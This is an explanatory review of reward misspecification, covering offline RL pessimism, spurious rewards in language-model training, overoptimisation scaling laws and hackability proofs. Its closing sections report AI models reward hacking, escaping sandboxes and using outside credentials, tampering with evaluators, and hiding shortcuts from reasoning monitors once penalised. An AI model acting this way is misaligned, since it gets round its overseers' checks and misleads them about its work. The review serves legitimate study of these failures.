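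The explanation starts with the pessimism of offline algorithms, which give low values to actions and states that are rare or missing in the data. This is a precaution, because the data doesn't show what follows an untried action. The algorithm has to guess the action's value, and it can't correct a guess that is too high by trying the action. One pessimistic algorithm subtracts a penalty proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of times the action appears in a given state. An action with 100 records gets a tenth of the penalty of an action with one.

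Li and colleagues tested this algorithm on a small grid with a key that gave a reward of +1 and lava that gave −1. A recording ended when the agent touched the lava or time ran out. An agent that reached the key could stay there forever. The algorithm learned to reach the key with all three wrong rewards, while a policy that imitated the recordings failed.

A simplified version shows why. Suppose γ is 0.9, touching the key or the lava counts once, and the agent expects −1 on every step after the recordings run out. Running out is then worth −10 at the moment it happens.

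| Recorded behaviour | True reward | Zero reward | Random reward (on average) | Reversed reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Touches the lava on step 3 | −8.10 | −7.29 | −5.94 | −6.48 |
| Wanders until time runs out on step 10 | −3.49 | −3.49 | −0.23 | −3.49 |
| Reaches the key on step 5 and stays | 0.66 | 0 | 5.00 | −0.66 |

Going to the key is best in every column because it is the only behaviour that never runs out of data. But the pessimism must outweigh the wrong reward. If the reversed reward subtracted 1 for every step spent at the key, staying there would be worth −6.56, and wandering would look better. The agent would then go to the key only if it valued running out of data at less than about −19.

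Li and colleagues call this tendency a survival instinct. They proved that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves a different problem from the one its designer set:

maximise the return from the supplied reward, **while never leaving the data**

Imitation doesn't achieve the same thing because this constraint applies to every future step. A policy that copies recorded actions can copy the ones that lead into the lava, where the recording ends.

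The main theorem in "Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning" has three central conditions. The data must include the states and actions of the best policy, the algorithm must be pessimistic enough, and the data must have a positive bias, meaning that any policy that stays within the data and does well on the supplied reward also does well on the true one. Under these conditions, the agent has low regret on the true reward and is unlikely to leave the data.

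The conclusion depends mostly on the third condition, which comes close to assuming it, but the condition is still useful because it can be met in several ways. If an expert made all the recordings, an agent can stay within the data only by acting like the expert, whatever the reward is. The condition also holds if the supplied reward differs from the true one only by potential-based shaping, or if longer recordings contain better behaviour.

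In the hopper task, longer recordings show better performance because an episode ends when the robot drops too low, tilts too far or moves a joint too fast, according to limits that someone chose. When training on wrong rewards, Li and colleagues also removed the last transition of each fall, so that falling led to states the data didn't cover. They ran similar tests on 15 robot-arm tasks. Failed attempts there timed out after 500 steps, while successful ones ended with a marker that the algorithms treated as a state lasting indefinitely. So even after the researchers replaced the reward, the recordings still contained another signal of success.

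### When staying within the data is the wrong thing to do

Without that second signal, the effect mostly disappears. In halfcheetah, a running task where every episode lasts 1,000 steps however badly the robot runs, agents trained on wrong rewards mostly did no better than imitation. When the recordings mixed mediocre and expert running, the agents' scores fell further the more the reward differed from the true one.

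Varied data can also weaken the effect. Some hopper datasets came from many different policies, so an agent could stay within the data in many ways, and agents trained on wrong rewards generally did worse than agents trained on the true one. Researchers usually want data to be as varied as possible so that an agent with a good reward can find a better policy, but that variety also means a bad reward can do more harm.

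The choice of algorithm matters too. The two algorithms proven to be pessimistic performed best with wrong rewards, while CQL, a popular algorithm, did much worse, especially on data from a two-legged walking robot.

The same robustness to wrong rewards can make an agent ignore a correct one. If a designer wants the hopper to move backwards but has only recordings of it moving forwards, the reversed reward is roughly correct, and an agent that still hops forwards has failed. Q-learning taught the cleaning robot to seek or avoid its dock depending on the sign of the reward, but a very pessimistic agent with narrow data may behave the same way whichever sign is used. Li and colleagues warn that if the data is biased against what the user wants, even the right reward won't lead to the right behaviour. They give the example of racial or gender bias in recorded decisions, which a designer can't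 easily remove by changing the rewards.

A designer can use the same effect deliberately by choosing which data to leave out. On a set of safety tasks, Li and colleagues deleted every transition that had incurred a safety cost and trained agents on the rest with ordinary offline algorithms. The agents did about as well as the best specialised safe algorithms, although they still incurred high costs on one group of tasks.

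### A coin toss that raised a mathematics score

The result for language models is more surprising, because the model trains on its own unfiltered responses. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used GRPO with five different rewards to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics. They sampled 16 responses to each problem and applied no penalty for drifting from the original model. Before training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500.

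| A response earns 1 if | Gain after 300 steps (points) |
|---|---|
| its answer is right | 29.1 |
| its answer matches the model's most common answer before training | 27.1 |
| its answer matches a common wrong answer | 24.1 |
| a coin toss comes up heads | 21.4 |
| it contains a non-empty answer box | 13.8 |

Training also worked when the chance of a random reward was 70%, 30% or even 0.1%, though at different speeds. When the chance was zero, every advantage was zero, so the model didn't change.

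The same rewards did little for models from other families, such as Llama and OLMo, and some of them got worse when trained on random rewards. The smaller Qwen model that Rad and colleagues trained also barely improved when J was zero.

The gains also depended on the test. On the 2024 AIME problems, random rewards raised the score by 10.2 points and correct rewards by 15.3. On the 2025 problems, which postdate the model's training data, every reward except the correct one changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. AIME has 30 problems, so each is worth more than three points.

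Some of the five rewards carry more information about correctness than others. The random reward is a coin toss unrelated to the response, but a model has to do much of a calculation correctly to reach a common wrong answer. Some of the answers labeled wrong may also have been right, as Zhu and Kang found when they checked a similar set. The success of training on the random reward therefore needs the most explanation.

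Shao and colleagues found part of the explanation in the model's use of Python code. Before training, 65% of its responses contained code. It could not run the code, so it predicted the output itself. It got about 61% of these responses right, compared with about 28% of the others. After training with random rewards, up to 95.6% of its responses contained code.

If accuracy with and without code had stayed the same, this switch would have raised the overall score to about 59.5%, accounting for nearly half of the gain. The estimate is crude because the problems the model first solved without code may be harder or easier than the rest. Averaged over the rewards, problems on which the model switched from words to code accounted for 58.3% of the improvement.

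The researchers also produced much of the gain without any training. They raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 15 points by making each response begin with a sentence saying that it would use Python. The same sentence lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score by 21.6 points. Even a prompt of meaningless placeholder Latin raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score from 49.4% to 68.8%. The model was evidently already capable of much better than its starting score, and many changes could bring out that ability.

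### How clipping could give noise a direction

Shao and colleagues attribute the preference for code under random rewards to the clip that limits each update. The rewards alone would not favour code, because under GRPO they produce positive and negative advantages that cancel on average. Even when most of the rewarded responses are right, most of the penalised ones are too.

GRPO makes several updates from one batch of responses, eight in these runs. For each token, it tracks the ratio R of the current probability to the probability when the batch began. A positive advantage raises the token's probability, but the clip cancels this effect once R is above 1.2. A negative advantage lowers the probability, and the clip cancels that effect once R is below 0.8. With random advantages, the average push is therefore

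- zero while R is between 0.8 and 1.2
- downwards when R is above 1.2, because only the negative advantages still count
- upwards when R is below 0.8, because only the positive ones still count

Clipping thus pulls a token back towards its old probability after it has drifted too far. For a likely token, one side of this restraint is missing:

| Probability at the start of the batch | Average push is upwards below | Average push is downwards above |
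|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.68 | 1.02 |
| 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 0.02 | 0.016 | 0.024 |

No probability can exceed 1, so nothing pulls the first token, or any other that starts above about 0.83, back down after it drifts upwards. A token that starts at 0.02 is pulled back down once it passes 0.024. The next batch starts from the new probabilities, so a likely token's increase can last. Over many batches, the model should increasingly favor what it already tends to write, which for Qwen2.5-Math-7B includes Python.

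Shao and colleagues tested this by removing the clip from the code, and by changing the batch sizes so that each batch led to only one update, which keeps R at 1. With normal clipping, token probabilities and the share of responses with code both rose. Without clipping, the model didn't improve on average. This evidence isn't clear-cut, because runs with one update per batch made only an eighth as many updates, and some runs without the clip reached high accuracy by chance. In the original version of June 2025, Shao and colleagues left the exact mechanism to future work. In the abstract of the February 2026 revision, they give clipping as the explanation and warn that large gains from random rewards may not reflect a real improvement in ability.

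In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with the same main settings and found nearly the opposite. Accuracy often rose without clipping and sometimes fell with it. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens at any point in training. They calculated that the ordinary part of the update was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping, and concluded that clipping provides no useful signal.

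That calculation doesn't rule out the clipping theory. With random rewards, the ordinary part of the update is noise, which partly cancels over time, whereas a small push in a constant direction adds up. The accumulated noise grows with the square root of the number of updates, so a steady push 17 times smaller would catch up after about 300. The push from clipping may be smaller or less steady than that. The runs that improved without clipping are better evidence against the theory.

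Chen and colleagues also measured entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many responses and low when it concentrates on a few. Entropy fell with clipping and rose without it, but accuracy improved in some runs under each condition. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on harder problems, clipping still reduced entropy, but accuracy fluctuated without improving. So clipping concentrates a model's probability on fewer responses, as Shao and colleagues proposed, but this is neither necessary nor sufficient for higher accuracy.

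### Remembered answers or a stronger model

In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) proposed that Qwen's training data had included the test questions. They gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 question and let them continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the correct answer in 53.6%. For Llama-3.1-8B the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a set of problems newer than both models, Qwen completed none of the questions word for word and answered 2% correctly. On this account, random rewards help the model retrieve memorised answers.

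To test this, Wu and colleagues wrote a program that generates long random sums, which can't have been in any model's training data. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on sums with five or ten steps. Because the model almost never got every decimal place right, the correct reward was a number between 0 and 1 that rose as the answer got closer to the true value. With this reward, the model improved steadily and eventually did better than the best of 16 attempts by the original model. Random rewards made training unstable and produced no reliable gain, and reversed rewards quickly ruined performance.

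Wu and colleagues conclude that this rules out mathematical ability as the explanation, because an able model should also have improved on the sums. But besides being new, the sums are a different kind of task from MATH-500, and the model is much less sure of its answers to them. Shao and colleagues also report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B kept its accuracy on familiar test questions with changed numbers, which it couldn't have done by recalling the old answers. It may have memorised the method for a type of question instead.

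Chen and colleagues argue that the strength of the model matters most. Suppose a model gets n of its 16 responses to a problem right. With correct rewards, the amounts by which the right responses score above the group average add up to n(16 − n)/16. With random rewards, that sum is zero on average, and its variance is a quarter of n(16 − n)/16.

| Right responses out of 16 | Signal lost | Variance |
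|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.75 | 0.44 |
| 8 | 4.00 | 1.00 |
| 14 | 1.75 | 0.44 |

Random rewards therefore disturb a model less when it gets most of its answers right, which fits the smoother training curves of models that start at around 70% accuracy. Chen and colleagues also show that, for such models, less of the loss comes from rewarding wrong answers. But the formula gives the same result for 2 right answers as for 14, and the average signal is zero in every row. The formula can explain why a strong model is stable under random rewards, but not why the model improves.

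Chen and colleagues' experiments support the theory better than the formula does. A Llama model that had learned from the stronger DeepSeek-R1 rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 in 100 steps of random rewards without clipping, before training became unstable. It also improved with clipping. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B gained much less, although its earlier training may have included the test problems. This suggests that such contamination is not enough to produce a large gain. The experiments don't justify Chen and colleagues' stronger conclusion that contamination can't explain the gains, because they report signs of it in both the Llama base model and its teacher.

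The accounts explain different observations:

| Observation | Clipping favours existing habits | The model remembers the test | The model is strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B gains but base Llama models don't | Yes, if the habit is useful | Yes | Yes |
| Random rewards do little on new problems | Only if the habit is less useful there | Yes | Yes, if the problems are harder |
| The distilled Llama gains | Possibly | Possibly | Yes |
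| Accuracy survives a change of numbers | Yes | Not by recall alone | Yes |
| Some runs gain without clipping | No | Not by itself | Not by itself |

The first two accounts are compatible. Wu and colleagues use the clipping argument to explain how the model retrieves memorised data. They disagree with Shao and colleagues mainly about whether clipping strengthens a way of solving problems or a stored answer. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) supports the stored-answer view and describes a circuit in the model through which this kind of training activates memorised data, along with a way to suppress it.

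*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) isolates the effect of the starting model more directly by comparing versions of one model saved at different points in its earlier training. When two versions were trained on the same responses with the same random rewards, the later one, which was already more accurate, improved more on average. Since everything else was the same, the difference must come from what the later version had already learned. The earliest versions barely improved even with correct rewards.

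Gupta and Joshi still considered the dispute open in October 2026, because the studies differ in their prompts, clipping and models. Chen and colleagues also cite work by Oertell and colleagues in which random rewards gave no consistent gain. The random sums and the 2025 AIME problems are both new and hard for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, so results on them can't distinguish memorization from mathematical ability. New problems about as hard as those in MATH-500 would make a better test.

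### Rewards that a model gives itself

A developer with no answer key can reward a model for giving consistent answers. In the most common version, the model answers a problem many times, and each response that matches the most frequent answer gets a reward of 1. Unlike a reward set by a coin toss, this reward depends on the response, but all its information comes from the model.

Early gains can be large. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, training with majority voting raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 12.9% to 40.2% on the 2024 AIME problems, the same problems it trained on. Some of that gain may come from memorization, since Wu and colleagues found that the model could complete a fifth of those problems word for word from the first 60% of their text.

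At the start of training, only 37% of the majority answers were right, yet 92% of the rewards were correct. This is possible because wrong answers usually differ from one another. Suppose a model gives 64 answers to a problem: four agree on the same wrong number, two are right, and the other 58 are all different. The 58 correctly earn 0, so 91% of the rewards are correct. But the four matching wrong answers are the only ones rewarded, and the two right answers earn 0. J for this problem is about −0.06, and GRPO pushes the model towards the wrong number even though most of the rewards are correct.

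Rewarding a model for matching its own most common answer makes it more consistent, which helps if that answer is usually right. In one study, a model's most common answer was wrong on 25.85% of MATH-500 problems and 73.33% of the 2024 AIME problems. If training did nothing except make that model always give its most common answer, it would score about 74% on MATH-500 and 27% on AIME.

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) found that rewards of this kind strengthen whatever preferences the model already has, and that early success gives way to collapse as training continues. Gupta and Joshi report that, in that study, training on a large set of problems collapsed within roughly 1,000 steps under every such reward, even with the most stable settings. In one majority-vote run, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps, while the reward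 kept rising. Small training sets prevented the collapse.

An average score may not show the damage. In one study, three models trained with majority voting as the reward stopped solving 21.6% of the problems and began solving only 0.7% new ones, while their accuracy on a single attempt stayed the same or rose. They became more reliable on problems they could already solve but lost the ones they had solved only occasionally.

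A little outside checking can prevent much of this collapse. One method rewards the majority answer only if a program can turn it into a formal statement and prove it in Lean. One model trained this way averaged 35.40 across nine tests, compared with 35.56 when trained with a full answer key. In another study, researchers supplied correct answers for 20% of the problems, which prevented collapse when they chose those problems carefully but not when they chose them at random.

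The outside check doesn't have to be very accurate. Only 25% to 39% of the answers that one verifier accepted were correct, but giving accepted answers extra weight in the vote still beat plain majority voting on all 15 combinations of model and test. Throwing out every answer the verifier rejected made the results worse. Methods that try to steady training without outside information can delay a collapse, but they can't correct a majority that is consistently wrong.

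### How far the data and the prior explain the results

A common reading of these experiments is that the data or the prior supplied the information missing from the reward. Something like this must be true for zero and random rewards, since they contained no information about the task. In the offline experiments, the information fairly clearly came from the length of the recordings. Good behaviour produced longer recordings, and the benefit mostly disappeared when every recording had the same length.

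This reading leaves out the algorithm's role, however. On the grid with the key and the lava, a pessimistic algorithm succeeded with the same recordings on which imitation failed. The choice of clipping also affected the language models' results, although researchers disagree about how. An algorithm can thus use regularities in its data or its starting policy to improve performance without a useful reward, but its designer has little control over which regularities it uses.

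For language models, "the prior" can also explain any result if it is judged good or bad only by whether the model improves. The explanation is more useful when researchers can measure the prior before training. Shao and colleagues did this in part by comparing each model's accuracy with and without code. Qwen2.5-7B got 39.9% of its responses with code right and 61.5% of those without, so more code should have lowered its score. As expected, making it begin its responses with Python lowered its score by 19.4 points.

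The improvement a prior can supply is also limited. On Wu and colleagues' random sums, the model beat the best of its 16 attempts before training only when it was trained with correct rewards.

A reward that works in one case can fail badly in another that looks similar. Shao and colleagues rewarded Qwen2.5-Math-7B for every response that contained the word "python". Within 20 steps, more than 99% of its responses used code, and its MATH-500 score rose. But when Egashira and colleagues rewarded the same word, it ruined their two main models' arithmetic. The training reward approached its maximum in both experiments, so a developer who looked only at that reward would have missed the failure.

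## What a stronger optimiser does with a flawed reward

A better learning algorithm does not repair a flawed reward. When researchers keep the flawed reward fixed and make the agent more capable, the true reward often rises for a while and then falls, sometimes suddenly. Yet the newest language models exploit loopholes less often than their predecessors, so the strength of the optimiser can't be the only factor.

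### Proxies that no optimiser can exploit

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked how good a proxy reward would have to be for any amount of optimisation to be safe. They call two reward functions hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

where J₁ and J₂ are the expected returns under the two rewards. If the first is the proxy and the second is the true reward, moving from π to π′ improves the proxy return and lowers the true one. If no such pair of policies exists, the proxy is unhackable, and an algorithm can never make things worse by increasing it.

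Their example is a household robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1, but the proxy reward leaves out one or two of them.

| Rooms cleaned | True reward | Proxy: attic and bedroom | Proxy: attic only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bedroom and kitchen | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| All three | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The attic-only proxy is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. The two-room proxy is unhackable as long as the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, with nothing in between. A proxy can also get the rooms' relative values wrong and still be unhackable. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that gives 1 for each is unhackable. But if the kitchen is worth 3, the same proxy is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom above cleaning the kitchen alone,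 even though those two rooms are together worth only 2.5.

Even the two-room proxy becomes hackable once the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy cleans only the attic, and another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic nine days out of ten. The first policy gets a higher proxy reward than the second (1 versus 0.9) but a lower true reward (1 versus 1.9).

Skalse and colleagues proved that this happens in every environment. Over the set of all stochastic policies, a proxy is unhackable only if one of the two rewards is trivial, meaning that it gives every policy the same return, or if the two rank all policies identically. The proof is easiest for policies that can toss a coin at the start and then stick to one of two plans:

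1. Suppose a pair of rewards is unhackable and neither is trivial. Then some policy is best under both and some policy is worst under both, since otherwise the two rewards would rank a pair of policies in opposite orders. Rescale both returns so that the worst policy gets 0 and the best gets 1.
2. Suppose some other policy gets 0.6 from the proxy and 0.4 from the true reward. Tossing a fair coin between the best and worst policies gets 0.5 from both. The proxy ranks this policy above the coin toss, but the true reward ranks it below, so the pair is hackable after all.
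3. The same argument works for any two different scores, with a coin weighted to land between them. Every policy must therefore have the same rescaled score under both rewards.

Skalse and colleagues needed a different proof for policies that choose afresh in each state, because such policies can't stick to the result of a coin toss, but they reached the same conclusion. It also holds for policies that come close to the highest possible proxy return, so ignoring policies that a good algorithm would never settle on doesn't help. Useful unhackable proxies are guaranteed to exist only when the list of possible policies is finite, as it was for the robot before it could act at random.

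The definition is very strict, because a single pair of policies is enough to make a proxy hackable, however small the loss and however unlikely the agent is to find them. Skalse and colleagues accept that an agent learning to wash dishes is unlikely to solve climate change in the process, but the definition still counts a policy that would. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the definition clearly too restrictive and looks for one that separates reasonable proxies from rewards unrelated to the goal. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) keeps the definition but applies it to only two policies, a reference policy and the best policy under a corrected proxy. It proves that the corrected proxy is unhackable over those two.

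So the theorem rules out a general guarantee, but it doesn't show how often training will go wrong or whether a more capable agent is at greater risk.

### Nine flawed rewards and more capable agents

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested this by varying four things that affect an agent's capability: the size of its neural network, the length of its training, the precision of its actions and the quality of its observations. They trained agents on nine flawed proxy rewards, which they wrote for four simulated environments. For the main comparison, they made the networks between a hundred and ten thousand times larger, depending on the environment.

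| Environment | Flaw in the proxy | Did the true reward fall with size? | Was the change abrupt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Uses average speed instead of commuting time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near a merge | Yes | Yes |
| COVID policy | Penalises harm to health too little | No | No |
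| COVID policy | Leaves out political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid, an Atari game | Gives smooth movement too little weight | No | No |
| Riverraid | Adds a penalty for shooting | No | No |
| Insulin dosing | Uses health risk instead of cost | Yes | No |

In the third row, the agent controls a car that has to join a motorway. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger ones learned to stop the car on the slip road and leave it there. Suppose there are 20 other cars, and all 21 drive at 20 metres per second if the agent's car merges. If it stops, the others can drive at 25, and the average speed rises to 23.8. But if the stopped car takes more than 250 seconds to travel a kilometre, the average journey over that distance takes longer than if it had merged.

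Pan and colleagues call such abrupt changes phase transitions. They are a problem for anyone monitoring a series of models, because the trend among the smaller ones gives no warning. The small networks kept traffic flowing, and their results gave no sign that a larger one would make cars park.

Increasing the other three capabilities had similar but weaker effects. In traffic, more precise control left the proxy reward about the same and lowered the true reward. More COVID testing, which gave the agent better information, lowered the true reward slightly. In Riverraid, longer training on the proxy that undervalues smooth movement first raised both rewards and then lowered the true one. Larger networks had done no harm with that proxy, though.

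In most cases, the proxy and true rewards had a strong positive correlation across an agent's attempts, so most of the proxies were not simply bad. Among the environments tested, the correlation was negative only in the merging task with average speed as the proxy. But a correlation describes the behaviour an agent already shows, and a more capable agent may find behaviour for which it no longer holds.

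Pan and colleagues wrote the proxies to be flawed, so five out of nine is not an estimate of how often rewards fail in practice. They also chose what counted as the true reward. In the insulin task, larger networks protected the patient's health better but used more insulin. At $1,350 per emergency visit and $0.32 per unit of insulin, the treatment costs more than it saves if preventing one visit takes more than about 4,200 extra units. A patient who could afford the insulin might not consider that a failure.

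### How the true score rises and falls

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect in language models closely enough to fit a formula. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people, because collecting enough human judgements would have been expensive. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they used most of the labels to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then trained a language model with PPO to score highly on one of the smaller models, the proxy, and scored its responses with the large model to get the true score.

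Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the policy it started from. It is zero before training and grows as the policy's behaviour changes. The gain in true score followed

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where α and β are constants fitted to each reward model. The first term is the improvement that the proxy brings, and the second is what its errors take away. The slope of this curve is α − β − β log d, so the score peaks at

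d* = e^(α/β − 1)

where it equals βd*. All of the gain has gone by the time d reaches e^(α/β), which is about 2.7 times the distance to the peak for any α and β.

With α = 1 and β = 0.4, chosen only for illustration, the gain is 1.00 at d = 1 and 1.45 at d = 2. It peaks at 1.79 when d is about 4.5, then falls to 1.35 at d = 8 and 0.07 at d = 12. At d = 16 the model is 1.74 points worse than before training, although its proxy score may still be rising. A developer who stopped at d = 2 would have had four-fifths of the peak gain.

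The formula can't be right at d = 0, where it implies an infinite slope, but the alternatives that Gao and colleagues tried fitted worse. They also studied best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n responses and a reward model picks the highest-scoring one. Although this involves no training, the true score again rises and then falls, this time as d(α − βd). Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested it successfully up to n = 60,000. That increase in n raises the divergence only from about 6 to about 10, because the divergence grows with the logarithm of n.

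With a better reward model, the peak comes later. With PPO, β varied with the size of the reward model, while α stayed nearly the same. In the example above, lowering β from 0.4 to 0.35 would raise the divergence at the peak from 20 to 41 and the best score by a quarter. More data also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance.

A larger policy didn't make the problem worse, which seems to conflict with Pan and colleagues' results. A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from training than one with 1.2 billion, because it started from a better position. Its true score peaked at almost the same divergence, and the gap between proxy and true scores was almost the same. However, the comparison covers only two sizes, and both models could write competent responses before this training. Pan and colleagues trained their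 agents from scratch, and some of the larger ones learned behaviour that the smaller ones never found.

Gao and colleagues also worked out what purely random errors would do. If the proxy is the true reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, then each extra point on the proxy brings on average

Var(true) / (Var(true) + Var(noise))

points of true reward. With equal variances that is half a point. It is never negative, so noise of this kind makes the proxy score too optimistic but can't make the true score fall. The fall in the experiments must come from errors of another kind. This matches the experiments with corrupted verifiers, where random mistakes mostly slowed learning and exploitable ones could ruin it.

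### What later work confirmed and revised

Some newer methods, called direct alignment algorithms, train a language model on people's comparisons without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that these methods overoptimise too, and that Gao and colleagues' formula fits them when GPT-4's judgements of the responses are used as the true score. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve. Correcting for the tendency to write longer responses did not prevent overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

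*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) revises the formula itself. It uses a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the source of true scores and trains proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. Performance then grows roughly in proportion to

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons in the training data and K is the divergence the policy may use. While K is the smaller of the two, performance rises in proportion to √K, which is d, much like the first term of the older formula. Once K exceeds log M, up to a constant factor, further optimisation brings nothing, because the data don't contain enough information about what people prefer.

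The new formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in performance, and it held across different model sizes and levels of noise. It predicts that performance levels off where the old formula predicts a decline. The two needn't conflict, because the new formula comes from a proof of the best performance possible within a given budget, and a policy can still do worse than that if it optimises the flawed reward too far.

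The best achievable performance grows with the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, so a thousand times as much data improves the best achievable performance by a factor of only √2, or about 41%. By this account, making the optimiser stronger without adding data soon stops helping.

### How often current models hack

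Reward hacking is now common enough in language models that evaluators publish rates for it, though the rates depend heavily on the tasks. In June 2025 the evaluator METR reported that OpenAI's o3 reward hacked in about 30% of its attempts at one set of research tasks, but in under 1% of its attempts at a larger and more varied set. On the first set, the model could usually read the scoring code.

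In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan (2026) launched a public tracker that includes a test of reward hacking. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports rates from its 25 scenarios. Anthropic has tested its own models in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to isolate programs from other systems. Most of the tasks could not be completed without escaping the sandbox. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) lists how often each model used files or credentials from outside it.

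| Model | Gray Swan: reward hacking | Anthropic: went outside the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% | 3.3% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | |
| Claude Mythos 5 | | 39% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | | 21% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | | 3.1% |

Leaving a sandbox to finish a task is a shortcut similar to reward hacking, and its rate fell by more than 90% between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2. The later model was not weaker, as it roughly doubled Mythos 5.1's results at finding security flaws in the Firefox browser. OpenAI similarly reports that GPT-6 Astra was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take misaligned actions, such as getting round controls, in realistic browsing and office settings.

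Small differences in the Gray Swan column may not mean much. Each of the 25 scenarios is 4% of the test, so a model that always hacked in one scenario and never in the others would score about the same as Fable 5.2. The gap between 4% and 50% is too large to explain this way.

Even at a low rate, hacks can add up. According to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Gray Swan considers a rate very close to zero the right target, because agents meet opportunities to hack many times a day. If each opportunity were independent, an agent that hacks 4.1% of the time would have a 65% chance of hacking at least once in 25 opportunities, and one that hacks 0.8% of the time would have an 18% chance. But Gray Swan designed its scenarios to contain loopholes, and most ordinary tasks may offer fewer.

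Coding agents can fail in ways that are harder to notice, by writing programs that pass the tests and do little else. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 large programming tasks, from a data format parser to a complete operating system kernel. The agents could see tests that checked each feature separately. Hidden tests checked the same features in combination, as a real user would need them. Every leading agent passed nearly all of the visible tests but did worse on the hidden ones, and the gap between the two was larger for smaller models.

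Zhao and colleagues use this gap as their measure of reward hacking. The gap must also include some honest failures, since a weak programmer can build features that work separately but break when combined. Either way, passing the visible tests was weak evidence that the software worked.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tests for more deliberate shortcuts in tasks that require using several tools in sequence. An agent can skip a verification step, infer the answer from information stored alongside the task, or tamper with the functions that evaluate its work.

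### A penalty that changed the reasoning

Developers often detect hacking by reading the reasoning a model writes before its answer. In one example from OpenAI, a model working on an impossible coding task wrote about whether hidden tests would run after it submitted its work and catch what it had done. Penalising this kind of reasoning during training might seem sensible.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning too. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

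Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives more detail. The run was small and did not contribute to any production model. While words associated with hacking were disappearing from the reasoning, features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. If the number of hacks rose in proportion to those features, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number not mentioned in the reasoning rose from about 11 to 46. A monitor that searched the reasoning for suspicious words would have shown a large improvement.

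The ordinary policy gradient update makes the model more likely to take a shortcut without discussing it, because such responses receive the full reward, while responses that discuss the same shortcut receive the reward minus the penalty. The penalty was meant to discourage shortcuts, but it was a proxy that depended partly on what the response said.

In a comparable run where the penalty no longer covered the reasoning, the amount of hacking vocabulary stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model's silence about hacking, but weaker evidence that it caused the increase in hacking, because a model may learn to exploit a flawed reward even without such a penalty.

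Something similar can happen when nobody penalises particular words. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes training open models in environments with loopholes. When the training included a penalty for drifting from the original model, the models learned to exploit the loopholes while writing reasoning that falsely described solving the problem, possibly because honest-looking reasoning is closer to what the original model would have written and so incurs a smaller penalty.

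Google's stated policy is to avoid training directly against the monitors that read its models' reasoning, according to a passage the blogger thezvi quotes in *Gemini 4 Argon*. Google uses what the monitors find mainly to close loopholes in its training environments.

### Why newer models may hack less

Pan et al. and Gao et al. varied the optimiser while keeping the flawed reward fixed. Between two generations of a commercial model, the developer may change the algorithm, rewards, training environments and training examples at the same time. A fall in reward hacking between generations therefore doesn't contradict the earlier experiments, but it also doesn't show which change caused the fall.

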